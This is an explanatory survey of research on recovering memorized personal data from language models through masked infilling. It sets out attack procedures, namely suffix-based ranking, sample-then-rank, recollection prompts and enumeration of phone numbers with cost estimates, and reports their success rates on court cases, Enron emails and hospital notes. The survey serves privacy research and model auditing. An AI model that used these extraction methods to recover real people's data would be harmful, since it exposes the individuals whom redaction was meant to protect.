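# Masked infilling as a route to extracting memorized personal data

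## How language models fill gaps, and what it means to extract memorized data

Masked infilling is the task of restoring a missing stretch of text from the words on both sides of it. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how probable one piece of text is given another. It can fill a gap correctly because it has learned how similar sentences usually run, or because it has memorized that exact sentence from its training text. General knowledge of English helps very little when the missing text is somebody's phone number, so a correct answer usually means the model memorized it. Infilling is therefore a possible way to extract personal data from a model.

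Research on leaks of memorized data developed around models that write from left to right. Researchers give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it continues with the original words. Other models can fill a gap using the text both before and after it, which may or may not make a particular person's data easier to recover.

Personal data, or personally identifiable information (PII), is text that identifies a person or gives a fact about an identifiable person, such as a name, an email address or a diagnosis. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a full name or a phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. Gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63 and 87% of the US population, according to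 estimates cited in the paper.

### Four ways to train on one sentence

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take an invented sentence:

Please call Mira Tolland on 555 0142 before Friday.

Suppose the tokenizer splits the example sentence into ten tokens: seven words, the two halves of the number and the full stop. (A real tokenizer would probably split the surname and the digits into smaller pieces.) All four kinds of training hide some of the tokens, and for each hidden position the model gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The four kinds of training differ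 in which tokens they hide and what stays visible around them.

An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, predicts each token from the ones before it:

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over every position i

When an autoregressive model predicts "555", it uses the preceding words, "Please call Mira Tolland on", but not the later words, "before Friday". Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn gives the probability of the whole sentence, so the model can score a finished text as well as write one.

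Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted each prediction to draw on both sides. That is awkward in a network with many layers, because a token connected to all its neighbours can reach itself through them and the prediction becomes trivial. Their remedy was to choose 15% of the positions at random and predict only those. A blank symbol replaces the chosen token 80% of the time and a random token replaces it 10% of the time. In the remaining 10% the token stays as it was. The last two cases are there because the blank symbol never appears once somebody adapts the model to a practical task. With x̃ for the altered sentence, the loss is

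L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the chosen positions i only

In a ten-token sentence, that means one or two positions. If "0142" is randomly selected, the input is "Please call Mira Tolland on 555 ____ before Friday." The model has the text on both sides of the gap, including half of the number.

Fill-in-the-middle training (FIM) gets an autoregressive model to use later text without any change to the model itself. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut documents at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and moved the middle to the end. Marker tokens show where each part begins. With the cuts on either side of the phone number, the example turns into a prefix marker, "Please call Mira Tolland on", a suffix marker, "before Friday.", a middle marker, "555 0142", and an end marker to signal that the middle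 has joined up with the suffix. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, applied to the rearranged sequence y:

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

By the time the model reaches "555", both the prefix and the suffix are in its input. Bavarian and colleagues rearranged half of the documents in their main runs and counted the loss on all three parts, so the model also kept learning to write from left to right. Infilling naturally suits code assistants, since a programmer's cursor often sits between existing lines. To request a filling, the software sends the prefix and suffix with their markers, followed by the middle marker.

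Masked diffusion models go back to BERT's blanks but vary how many there are. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens in this way. For each training text they drew a masking level t at random between 0 and 1, then hid every token with probability t. Writing xₜ for the text with its blanks, the loss is

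L = average over t and over random masks of (1/t) × −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | xₜ), summed over the masked positions i

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the factor 1/t compensates for the changing number of blanks. At t = 0.2 the example sentence has about two blanks, each with a weight of 5. At t = 0.8 it has about eight, each with a weight of 1.25, so the total weight is ten in both cases. Because the number of blanks varies, the model may have to predict "555" from nearly the whole sentence or from almost nothing.

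When the masking level varies over the full range, this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which next-token training minimizes directly. Nie and colleagues use that bound to argue that LLaDA is a proper generative model, unlike a masked model with a fixed masking ratio. LLaDA generates text by starting with a row of blanks, predicting all of them at once, keeping some predictions, blanking the others again (often the least confident ones), and repeating. It infills text the same way, but with blanks only in the gap.

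Under these definitions, the objectives treat a phone number very differently. If a tokenizer splits the number into six tokens, BERT's training selects all six at once with a probability of about 0.15⁶, or once in 88,000 passes over the sentence. In masked diffusion, the probability is t⁶ averaged over all t, which is one in seven. But this mostly happens at high masking levels, so when all six tokens are masked, on average seven eighths of the surrounding text is masked too. In FIM training, a short number in a long document falls in the middle part about a third of the time, usually along with much other text. An attacker would want the model to fill in only the number, with all the surrounding text in place. Next-token training never includes this task, and the other three objectives rarely do. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can do it anyway.

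### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a piece of training text if it can reproduce that text and could not have done so without training on it. The second condition is harder to check. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter et al., 2024) uses a counterfactual test that compares a model trained on an example with a control model trained without it. The example counts as memorized only if the first model completes it and the control does not. Training a separate control for every example would take far too much compute, so the study uses a single control model that was trained on none of the test examples. It also accepts near misses, up to an edit distance of 10% of the text's length. That tolerance makes little sense for phone numbers, because changing one digit gives someone else's number.

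Extraction means recovering memorized text by querying the model. The usual procedure, discoverable extraction, splits a training example in two, often into 50 tokens and the next 50, prompts the model with the first part and checks whether the output exactly matches the second. Wang and Asokan (2026) generalize this procedure in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*. Their version can hide any set of positions, and the passage counts as extracted if the model restores every hidden token. The usual prefix prompt is the special case in which all the hidden positions are at the end. They use the term targeted infilling for the case in which only the personal data is hidden and the model is given the rest of the passage.

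These definitions are relative to a prompt. If a model produces a number only when the attacker supplies the exact paragraph around it, the model has memorized the number, but someone without that paragraph is unlikely ever to see it.

Membership inference has a narrower goal than extraction: to determine whether a given text was in the training data. This alone can cause harm. If a model trained only on notes from a kidney clinic, then showing that Mira Tolland's note was among them reveals that she is a patient there, even if the model never reproduces any of it. Lukas and colleagues describe the difference between membership inference and extraction as the difference between learning who provided the training data and learning whom it contains information about.

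### What the attacker already holds

Lukas and colleagues define three attackers, using a formal game for each. All three can only send text to the model and read the probability of every possible next token. They differ in what information they start with.

In the extraction game, the attacker has no passage from the training data but knows how the model was trained, what sort of text it was trained on and how many distinct items of personal data that text contains. The attacker queries the model and lists names, numbers or addresses that seem to come from the training data. Success is the share of the distinct personal data items in the training data that appear on the list.

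A reconstruction attacker has a training passage with the personal data removed and tries to recover one item. In the game, all the other personal data is missing too, so the attacker would see the example sentence as "Please call ____ on ____ before Friday." and have to name the number without being told whose it is. Targeted infilling, as Wang and Asokan define it, gives the attacker more information because only the target is hidden, so Mira Tolland's name would stay visible. Results from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

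The inference attacker has the same passage and a list of candidates, such as a company's internal phone directory, that includes the right answer. With 99 wrong numbers on the list, blind guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The model only has to rank the true number above the others. Wang and Asokan describe targeted infilling as an upper bound on what a maximally informed adversary can recover, but that holds only for adversaries without such a list.

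Reconstruction uses the text after the gap, so the threat depends largely on whether anyone holds redacted training passages. Wang and Asokan name two ways this could happen: a regulator or court orders the release of documents with the personal data removed, or part of the data leaks. Large releases do happen. After an investigation, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published about 600,000 emails from 158 employees of the energy company Enron, although it left the names in. Researchers have used the emails to study memorization ever since. A hospital could also fine-tune a model on its full notes and later share a redacted set with researchers. In each case, the model must have trained on the original text and the attacker must hold the redacted copy. This is a narrower threat than a stranger typing prompts into a chatbot, but it exposes the people redaction was meant to protect.

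An autoregressive model without FIM training has no built-in way to use a suffix when generating text for a gap. It can still make some use of the suffix through sample-then-rank, which samples candidates for the gap and scores the whole passage with each one inserted.

### Measures of success

Recall is the share of the personal data in the training text that the attacker recovers, and precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right. Suppose the training text contains 200 distinct phone numbers and an attacker lists 50 numbers, 20 of which appear in that text. Recall is 20/200, or 10%, and precision is 20/50, or 40%. Low precision makes an attack less useful because the attacker cannot tell which numbers are right without checking each one.

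Exact-match recall gives no credit for a number with one digit wrong. When Wang and Asokan reveal only part of a passage, they pool the personal data from all the model's outputs and compare it with everything in the test passages, so a number from one passage counts even if the model produces it for another. For targeted infilling, they require the right item in the right gap. Lukas and colleagues likewise score reconstruction and inference by top-1 accuracy, the share of gaps in which the attacker's single best guess is correct.

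Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), for a text of n tokens

If a model gives "555" a probability of 0.5 and then "0142" a probability of 0.125, the perplexity of the number is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Researchers measure perplexity on unseen text to evaluate a model, and lower is better. Attackers use it to compare candidate numbers, since a passage should have lower perplexity with the memorized number than with a wrong one.

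Recall and top-1 accuracy both depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Many tests allow only one, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that such tests can miss memorized text. In one example, the model ranked the correct token second at a single position, and its output diverged from the correct text from there on. With random sampling, it produced the full 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six queries on average.

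They therefore call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent queries produce it at least once with a probability of p or more. If a single query succeeds with probability q, all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the condition becomes

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the phone number above, q = 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. An attacker needs 11 queries for a 50% chance of seeing the number and 36 for a 90% chance. Repeated queries are a realistic worry with phone numbers because the attacker can check each answer by dialling it. Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values of n and p, arguing that a risk that is tolerable for stock phrases may not be tolerable for personal data.

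A larger number of queries, n, makes it more likely that a model will produce a match by chance. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same measure on emails that the model had never trained on. With p at 0.1 and a very large number of queries, fewer than 1% of those emails could be extracted, compared with more than 5% of the training emails. This result is reassuring for 50-token passages but less so for phone numbers, because a seven-digit number has only ten million possible values and the first few digits are often easy to guess.

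In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the measure to gaps anywhere in a text. For an autoregressive model, one pass over the passage gives q exactly. A diffusion model may fill the blanks in a different order each time, which changes q, so the researchers average q over several runs.

### Why developers have to care

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous information, so anyone releasing a model has an interest in having it count as anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on when a model does. Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data* reports that the likelihood of identifying, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model should be "insignificant",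 as should the likelihood of extracting their data through queries. Both assessments must consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. The authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

A developer who has tested a model only with prefixes has examined one of those means. If infilling recovers more, and if somebody is reasonably likely to hold the redacted text, then a low extraction rate under prefix prompts is not conclusive. The Board's draft guidelines on anonymization of July 2026 address the attacker's position more explicitly. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), they take a "relative" approach, under which the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Applied to models, that reasoning would distinguish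 a stranger with a chat window from somebody with a redacted copy of the training text. Draft guidelines on web scraping from the same day also give developers a practical incentive to take measures against memorization. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) lists such measures among the safeguards that make a developer significantly more likely to show that scraping personal data for training was lawful.

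## How text after the gap narrows the answer

An attacker with a redacted copy of a training passage can read the text after the gap as well as the text before it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the later text is worth. Write X for the prefix, Z for a candidate answer and Y for the suffix. The probability that Z and then Y follow X factors in two ways:

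p(Z, Y | X) = p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z) = p(Y | X) × p(Z | X, Y)

Dividing by p(Y | X) gives

p(Z | X, Y) = p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z) / p(Y | X)

The divisor is the same for every candidate. A candidate's probability given both sides is therefore proportional to its probability given the prefix, times the probability of the suffix given the prefix and that candidate.

Consider an invented clinic note, "The nine o'clock patient was ____, who will bring the twins next time," in which only three names are possible. Given only the text before the gap, a model assigns the highest probability to Tomas Reeve. But it assigns the text after the gap a higher probability when the name is Mira Tolland, perhaps because it trained on this note.

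| Candidate | Probability from the prefix | Probability of the suffix | Product | Probability given both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Reeve | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| Mira Tolland | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.68 |
| Ines Corbay | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.022, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The best guess changes from Reeve to Tolland. A real suffix of a dozen words would have a far smaller probability than 0.05, but dividing all three suffix probabilities by a million would leave the last column unchanged, because only their ratios matter.

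A suffix that is equally likely after every candidate doesn't help identify the missing text. In "Please call Mira Tolland on ____ before Friday", based on ordinary English alone, "before Friday" is as likely after one phone number as another. It helps only if the model has memorized the sentence, so that the right number makes those exact words more likely. When the gap is a name, later words such as "her husband" or "the twins" can rule out some candidates even if the model hasn't memorized the text.

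### Why more context can still hurt

An ideal guesser knows the true probabilities and always picks the most probable candidate. On average, extra context cannot make it less accurate, since it could ignore the extra text and do as well as before. In symbols, its accuracy with the suffix is on the left and its accuracy without it is on the right:

Σ_Y max_Z p(Z, Y | X) ≥ max_Z p(Z | X)

In the example, always answering "Reeve" is right 50% of the time. Suppose the guesser answers "Tolland" when the note ends with the words about the twins, and "Reeve" otherwise. Notes with that ending make up 2.2% of all cases, including 1.5% where the patient is Tolland and 0.5% where it is Reeve. Accuracy therefore rises to 51%. But in that 0.5% of cases, the suffix leads the guesser to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the guarantee holds only on average.

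A trained model has no such guarantee because its probabilities are approximate. Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen (2023) note in *Meet in the Middle* that fill-in-the-middle models typically lean towards the last few tokens of the input, so the side of the gap further from the end of the input gets too little weight. These models are also trained on only one or a few of the many ways to cut each document. Lukas and colleagues found that very long contexts slightly lowered the accuracy of their attack on the autoregressive model GPT-2. They suspect that a model memorizes less per token in long texts.

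Even so, the suffix does help trained models fill gaps in ordinary text. *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (2020) compared versions of the smallest GPT-2 on missing sentences from three datasets. The version trained to infill had lower perplexity than the versions that used only the earlier text or only the later text.

### Scoring with an autoregressive model

An autoregressive model generates a candidate before it reaches the suffix, but it can score the completed passage afterwards. When the prefix and suffix are fixed, the passage's probability is proportional to the candidate's probability given both, by Bayes' rule. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) explains that evaluating a finished text is easy, but sampling a filling one token at a time from this two-sided distribution is intractable. Hu, Jain and colleagues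 fine-tuned the model to do that sampling, with the probability of the finished text as the reward.

Calculating the exact two-sided probability of even one token takes a lot of computation, because the divisor in Bayes' rule is a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can hold 128,000 entries. *Infilling Score* (Raoof, Rout and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sum by taking the ratio of two candidates' probabilities. In the clinic example, the ratio of Tolland to Reeve is 0.015 to 0.005, or three to one, and the divisor of 0.022 cancels out. The method compares each actual token with the token the model rates most likely given the prefix, which takes two passes through the model per token.

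Raoof and colleagues used the ratio for membership inference and tested it on a benchmark that treats older Wikipedia articles as seen in training and newer ones as unseen. On 32-token excerpts, their score ranked a seen text above an unseen one about 76.6% of the time, averaged over seven models. The best earlier method, which uses only preceding text, did so 74.6% of the time. The gain is small, but the score used only one later token at that length.

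Scoring still requires candidate fillings. Nguyen and colleagues note that finding the most probable filling with a left-to-right model takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a three-token gap has about two quadrillion possible fillings.

### Sample-then-rank

Lukas and colleagues get around this by letting the model propose a short list. Their reconstruction attack has four steps:

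1. A public masked language model, RoBERTa, fills any other gaps in the passage, since the attacker's copy lacks all the personal data.
2. The target model continues the prefix many times, with random sampling.
3. A tagging program picks out the names in those continuations, which become the candidates.
4. The target model computes the perplexity of the whole passage with each candidate in the gap, and the attacker chooses the candidate with the lowest.

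Step 4 does not always select the most probable passage, because perplexity is an average per token, so the ranking can favour long names. A ten-token passage with a total log-probability of −30 averages −3 per token, while a twelve-token passage with a total of −33 averages −2.75. The longer passage has the lower perplexity although it is about 20 times less probable.

The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on European Court of Human Rights cases, Enron emails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They sampled 64 candidates per gap. The baseline was prefix-only decoding, in which the model continues the prefix with its most probable next tokens. To avoid counting famous people, they excluded names that the model had predicted correctly before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of people's names that each attack recovered from models without privacy defences. Differentially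 private training kept all of these rates below 1%.

| Data and attack | Small (124M parameters) | Medium (355M) | Large (774M) | XL (1.6B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases, prefix only | 0.78 | 1.21 | 5.81 | 4.30 |
| Court cases, sample-then-rank | 2.25 | 3.36 | 18.27 | 13.11 |
| Emails, prefix only | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| Emails, sample-then-rank | 6.29 | 7.26 | 12.68 | 15.25 |
| Reviews, prefix only | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.99 |
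| Reviews, sample-then-rank | 0.42 | 1.31 | 1.69 | 6.40 |

Sample-then-rank recovered about three times as many names from the court cases and seven to eleven times as many from the emails. On the reviews, the increase was smaller with the small model and roughly threefold with the others. Lukas and colleagues attribute the large gain on emails to their layout, since an email usually names its recipient at the top, with little text before the name and the whole message after it.

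Some of the gain may come from sample-then-rank having 64 candidates to choose from, while the baseline has one, rather than from the suffix. Ranking the same 64 names by the prefix alone would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include that. Prefix-only ranking is still in use. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) picks the candidate with the highest probability after the prefix. In the clinic example, that rule would choose Reeve.

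Finding candidates was harder than ranking them. On the emails, the attack chose correctly about 70% of the time when the right name was in the candidate pool. If that rate holds for the largest model, which succeeded 15.25% of the time, the pool contained the right name in only about a fifth of cases. In the inference attack, the attacker doesn't need to find candidates because they start with a list that includes the answer. With 100 names on the list, GPT-2 Large picked the right one 70% of the time on court cases, 50% on emails and 28% on reviews. With 500 names, the figures fell to 51%, 34% and 16%.

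Wang and Asokan found that the same procedure also raised email recall on newer models, including LLaMA-2 and two diffusion models.

### Recollection and ranking

If the weak point is the candidate pool, the suffix should help build it. *R.R.* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that gives the model the entire masked passage and instructs it to copy the passage out with every placeholder replaced. The suffix is then already in the model's input when it reaches the gap in its copy. This gives an ordinary autoregressive model some of what fill-in-the-middle training provides, as long as it follows the instruction. The attacker repeats the request 40 times, and a tagging program collects the candidates.

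Ranking uses a second model as a yardstick. A common name tends to have a low loss in any model, whether or not it was in the private data. The attacker therefore also computes the loss under the public model that the developer started from. With L for the fine-tuned model's average loss from the candidate onwards, L₀ for the public model's loss on the same text and b for a constant, the score is

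C = (L − (L₀ + b)) / (L₀ + b)

and the lowest score wins. Suppose "John Smith" has a loss of 2.0 under the fine-tuned model and 2.1 under the public one, while "Mira Tolland" has 2.2 and 3.6. Ranking by L alone selects Smith. With b at 2, Smith scores −0.51 and Tolland −0.61, so Tolland wins because fine-tuning made her name so much less surprising. As b grows, the ranking approaches the one by L alone.

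Meng and colleagues tested four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on court cases, Enron emails and a set of synthetic texts from a privacy competition. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the missing item. The largest of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Attack | Court cases | Emails | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly for the missing item | 6.07 | 2.55 | 10.33 |
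| Prefix only | 13.51 | 19.00 | 8.30 |
| Sample-then-rank | 13.19 | 19.14 | 11.68 |
| Recollection and ranking | 25.68 | 33.31 | 28.93 |

Recollection and ranking had the highest accuracy for every model and dataset, ranging from 11% to 33%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the better candidates. Ranking the recollected candidates by L alone lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

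On the court cases and emails, sample-then-rank did about as well as prefix-only decoding, although Lukas and colleagues had reported large gains from it. Meng and colleagues found that repeated continuations of the prefix soon stopped producing new candidates, so the ranking step had few to choose from. Recollection was still finding new correct answers after 50 queries. The studies also differ in that Lukas and colleagues counted only people's names, while Meng and colleagues included dates and places. Places were easier to recover than names, probably because there are fewer of them and big cities are easy to guess.

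Longer passages usually helped. On court cases, accuracy rose from 23% for passages of 50 to 100 words to 35% for passages of 150 to 200 words. On emails, accuracy was slightly lower at 150 to 200 words than at 100 to 150. Each length range contains different passages, so the dip is only weak evidence that extra context lowered accuracy.

### Name cloze

Chat models had already answered two-sided prompts. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which novels OpenAI's models had memorized. Their "name cloze" test hides one character's name in a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains no other names. The prompt states that the passage was in the model's training data, that the answer is exactly one word long and that the model must guess. They ran 100 passages from each of 571 books. One of the researchers tried the same task using only the passages and got none right.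 Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

GPT-4 correctly filled in the character's name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. ChatGPT scored 82% and 43% on the same books. BERT, which received the passages without the instructions, scored close to zero on almost every book. The exception was *Fifty Shades of Grey*, at 13%, which the researchers found in a public copy of BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sources.

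The difference between the chat models and BERT is weak evidence about training objectives, because the chat models were far larger and had probably been trained on many copies of the famous books. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy was strongly correlated with the number of Google results for sentences from the book (a rank correlation of 0.74). BERT's one success suggests that a masked model can also recall a name when the book was in its training data. The risk looks lower for obscure people. GPT-4 averaged only 2% on English-language fiction from outside the US and Britain, and *OWL* (2025), which repeated the test across languages, found near-zero accuracy on less prominent works.

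Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, ran a similar comparison on real people. They hid the subject's name throughout 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and allowed five guesses. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of them. Masked models did worse than text-generating models even at the same size, but the researchers left out text generators that scored below random guessing, which tilts the comparison against masked models. On 7,673 anonymized Swiss court rulings, only two small masked models trained on legal text identified anyone, and they found a single person. GPT-4, tested on only 50 rulings, declined to guess.

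### What limits each route

Sample-then-rank can only return an answer it has sampled. If the model produces the right name after the prefix with a probability of 1%, at least one of 64 samples will contain it 47% of the time. If the probability is 0.1%, that falls to 6%, however highly the name would have ranked given the suffix.

An attacker can get round this with phone numbers by listing every possible value. Scoring every seven-digit number in a 100-token passage means processing a billion tokens. At the prices Lukas and colleagues quoted in 2023, $0.40 to $60 per million tokens, that would cost $400 to $60,000. An attacker who knows the first three digits needs to score only 10,000 candidates, for $0.40 to $60. Scoring candidates this way requires a service that returns the probability of every token in a submitted text. The model must also rank the right number above thousands of others.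 The fall in accuracy between lists of 100 and 500 names suggests that this would be hard.

Direct infilling needs no candidate list, but it succeeds only if every token is correct. In Wang and Asokan's test, before any fine-tuning on the Enron emails, the diffusion model LLaDA restored 38.5% of the tokens in hidden phone numbers but only 0.3% of the complete numbers. Familiar formatting presumably explains many of the correct tokens.

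Predicting all the blanks independently makes errors more likely because it can combine parts of different candidates. Suppose a model has narrowed a name to Mira Tolland (40%), Jonas Peake (30%) or Jonas Wren (30%). The most probable first name is Jonas and the most probable surname is Tolland, so the independent answer is "Jonas Tolland", which is not one of the three candidates. *X-FACTR* (2020), a benchmark of factual questions, therefore also tested filling the blanks from left to right, with each prediction conditioned on the earlier ones. Diffusion models can likewise fill the blanks over several steps. Luo and colleagues show an email address that LLaDA gets wrong in one step but right when it fills the blanks gradually.

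Direct infilling also tends to reveal the length of the missing text, because the attacker has to choose a number of blanks and researchers normally supply one for each missing token. If the tokenizer splits "Mira Tolland" into four tokens and the other candidates into three, four blanks identify the answer even without the suffix. The one-word rule in name cloze gives a weaker hint of the same kind. A real redacted document may have a single placeholder whatever the length of the name, so tests with the exact number of blanks overstate what an attacker could recover from it. The effect should be smaller for phone numbers than for names and email addresses, because a phone number's length usually follows from its format.

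Diffusion models infill better when given the right number of blanks. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) reports that too few blanks cut the answer short and too many lead the model to pad it. *DreamOn* (2026) found that code infilling performance dropped sharply when the number of blanks was fixed in advance instead of matching the length of the true answer. Training the model to add and delete blanks during generation recovered most of the loss.

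An attacker may be able to work out the length, however. The study of implicit lengths found that a model's average confidence at the first step peaks near the true length, so trying several lengths and comparing confidence can reveal it. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) estimates the length from the model's internal activations, generates candidates of several lengths in parallel, and chooses among them partly by how naturally the suffix follows. This is sample-then-rank again, except that the candidates already take the suffix into account. It still can't find the right answer if no candidate is correct, which is the case whenever all the lengths tried are wrong.

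## BERT and T5: why early attempts recovered little

BERT was the natural first model for testing two-sided extraction. By 2020 researchers were training versions of it on hospital notes and wondering whether they could publish the trained models. Over the next two years, several groups tried to recover patient data from such models and mostly failed. Their experiments are now of historical interest, since BERT's base version has 110 million parameters and current masked models have billions. They are also weaker evidence about infilling than one might expect, because very few gave BERT a sentence from its training text with only the personal data missing.

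### Hospital notes with invented names

US health privacy law bars researchers from sharing notes that identify patients, but nobody knew how risky it was to share a model trained on those notes. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried a range of attacks on such a model. They used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records with placeholders for patients' names, and replaced the placeholders with random names from US name lists. The notes mention only 27,906 of the 46,520 patients by name, so most of the tests cover those patients. About a tenth of those patients' 1.2 million notes name the patient. The researchers removed all digits when preparing the text, so the results cover names and diagnoses but not phone numbers.

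Besides training BERT on the ordinary notes, they trained two versions that should have been easier to attack. For one, they put the patient's name in front of every sentence. For the other, they replaced the notes with sentences such as "Mr. Tomas Reeve is a yo patient with asthma", one for each condition of each patient. ("Yo" is short for "year old", and the age is missing because of the digits.)

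The simplest attack used the same template. An attacker who knows a patient's name gives BERT the sentence with the condition blanked out, one blank per token, and measures how surprising each possible condition would be there. Lehman and colleagues scored the resulting ranking by its AUC, the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They ran the test with the hospital's ICD-9 diagnosis codes, and again with disease names that a program had found in the notes.

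| Ranking method | AUC, ICD-9 codes | AUC, conditions found in notes |
|---|---|---|
| Most common conditions first | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| BERT Base, ordinary notes | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| BERT Large, ordinary notes | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| BERT Base, name before every sentence | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| BERT Base, template sentences only | 0.614 | 0.784 |

Listing the most common conditions first, in the same order for every patient, worked far better than querying BERT. This baseline benefits from a few conditions that many patients share. When the researchers kept only conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, the baseline's score fell to 0.794, but the score of the BERT version trained on templates fell to 0.570.

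BERT beat chance on the ICD-9 codes when it received the surrounding sentence, but its AUC was 0.496 when it received only blanks. The patient's name may explain the difference, but so may the words "patient with" or the choice between "Mr." and "Mrs.", since some conditions are much more common in one sex.

Lehman and colleagues then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on BERT's internal summary of a sentence that pairs a patient with a condition. An attacker would need to know some patients' conditions already to train such a probe, and this one learned from 5,000 patients. On other patients it reached an AUC of 0.917 for ICD-9 codes. A probe that received only the condition, with no name, reached 0.932 because it had learned which conditions were common. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each condition, so that frequency could not help, the AUCs ranged from 0.44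 to 0.58.

Names alone were no easier to recover. A classifier trying to identify which patients' names had appeared in the notes scored 0.508, compared with 0.498 when it used a standard BERT that had not been trained on the notes. The researchers also gave BERT a first name and masked the surname. The AUC in this test is the chance that the right surname is more predictable for a patient mentioned in the notes than for one who isn't. It was 0.503 with ordinary notes, 0.517 with the name added before every sentence and 0.733 with training text built from templates. Even 0.733 is far from extraction, because the attacker has to supply the full names and the model only ranks them.

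In their last attack, the researchers generated text with BERT. BERT has no built-in way to do this, so they used Gibbs sampling, starting from a row of blanks, sometimes after a short opening, and repeatedly replacing one token with a draw from BERT's predictions. They generated 500,000 passages of 100 tokens from each model, picked out the names with a tagging program, and ranked the names by how much more probable each was under the clinical model than under standard BERT.

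Of the top 100 names from the model trained on ordinary notes, 16 belonged to patients, compared with 84 for the model trained on notes with a name in every sentence. But standard BERT produced 34, although it could not have memorized any of the notes. The ranking of its names relied partly on the clinical model, so it could have reflected some information from the notes. Sentences with a patient's name contained one of that patient's conditions 23.5% of the time, about twice the rate for standard BERT. Lehman and colleagues left open whether this came from memorized pairs of names and conditions or from learning which conditions hospital notes generally mention. They advised releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

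### Better writing and other attackers

The generated passages were clumsy, and better ones might have leaked more. *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?* (Vakili and Dalianis, 2021) tested this on the same model by running the sampling for 1,500 steps instead of 500 and letting BERT choose from a wider set of tokens. The new text had word frequencies closer to those of real notes and almost no leftover blanks, which had appeared in 5.5% of the earlier sentences.

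Leakage hardly changed. The share of name-bearing sentences that contained one of the patient's conditions rose from 23.5% to at most 25.5%. A condition the patient did not have appeared slightly more often, in 28 to 29% of these sentences, so an attacker could not trust the pairing of name and condition. About a tenth of the apparent matches depended on "Max", which can be a name or an ordinary word. Most of the conditions were common and vague, such as pain. The researchers found passages that the model seemed to have memorized, including a name and a condition, but these were exceptions.

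The attacker's knowledge could matter more than how well the model generates text. In *KART*, Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2021) describe each attack by the attacker's knowledge of the target, the anonymization of the training data, any other resources and the information the attacker wants. They trained two BERT models from scratch on 100,000 hospital records, one on a version with invented personal details and the other on a version with those details removed. Because they started from scratch, no name could have come from the books and Wikipedia articles used to train standard BERT.

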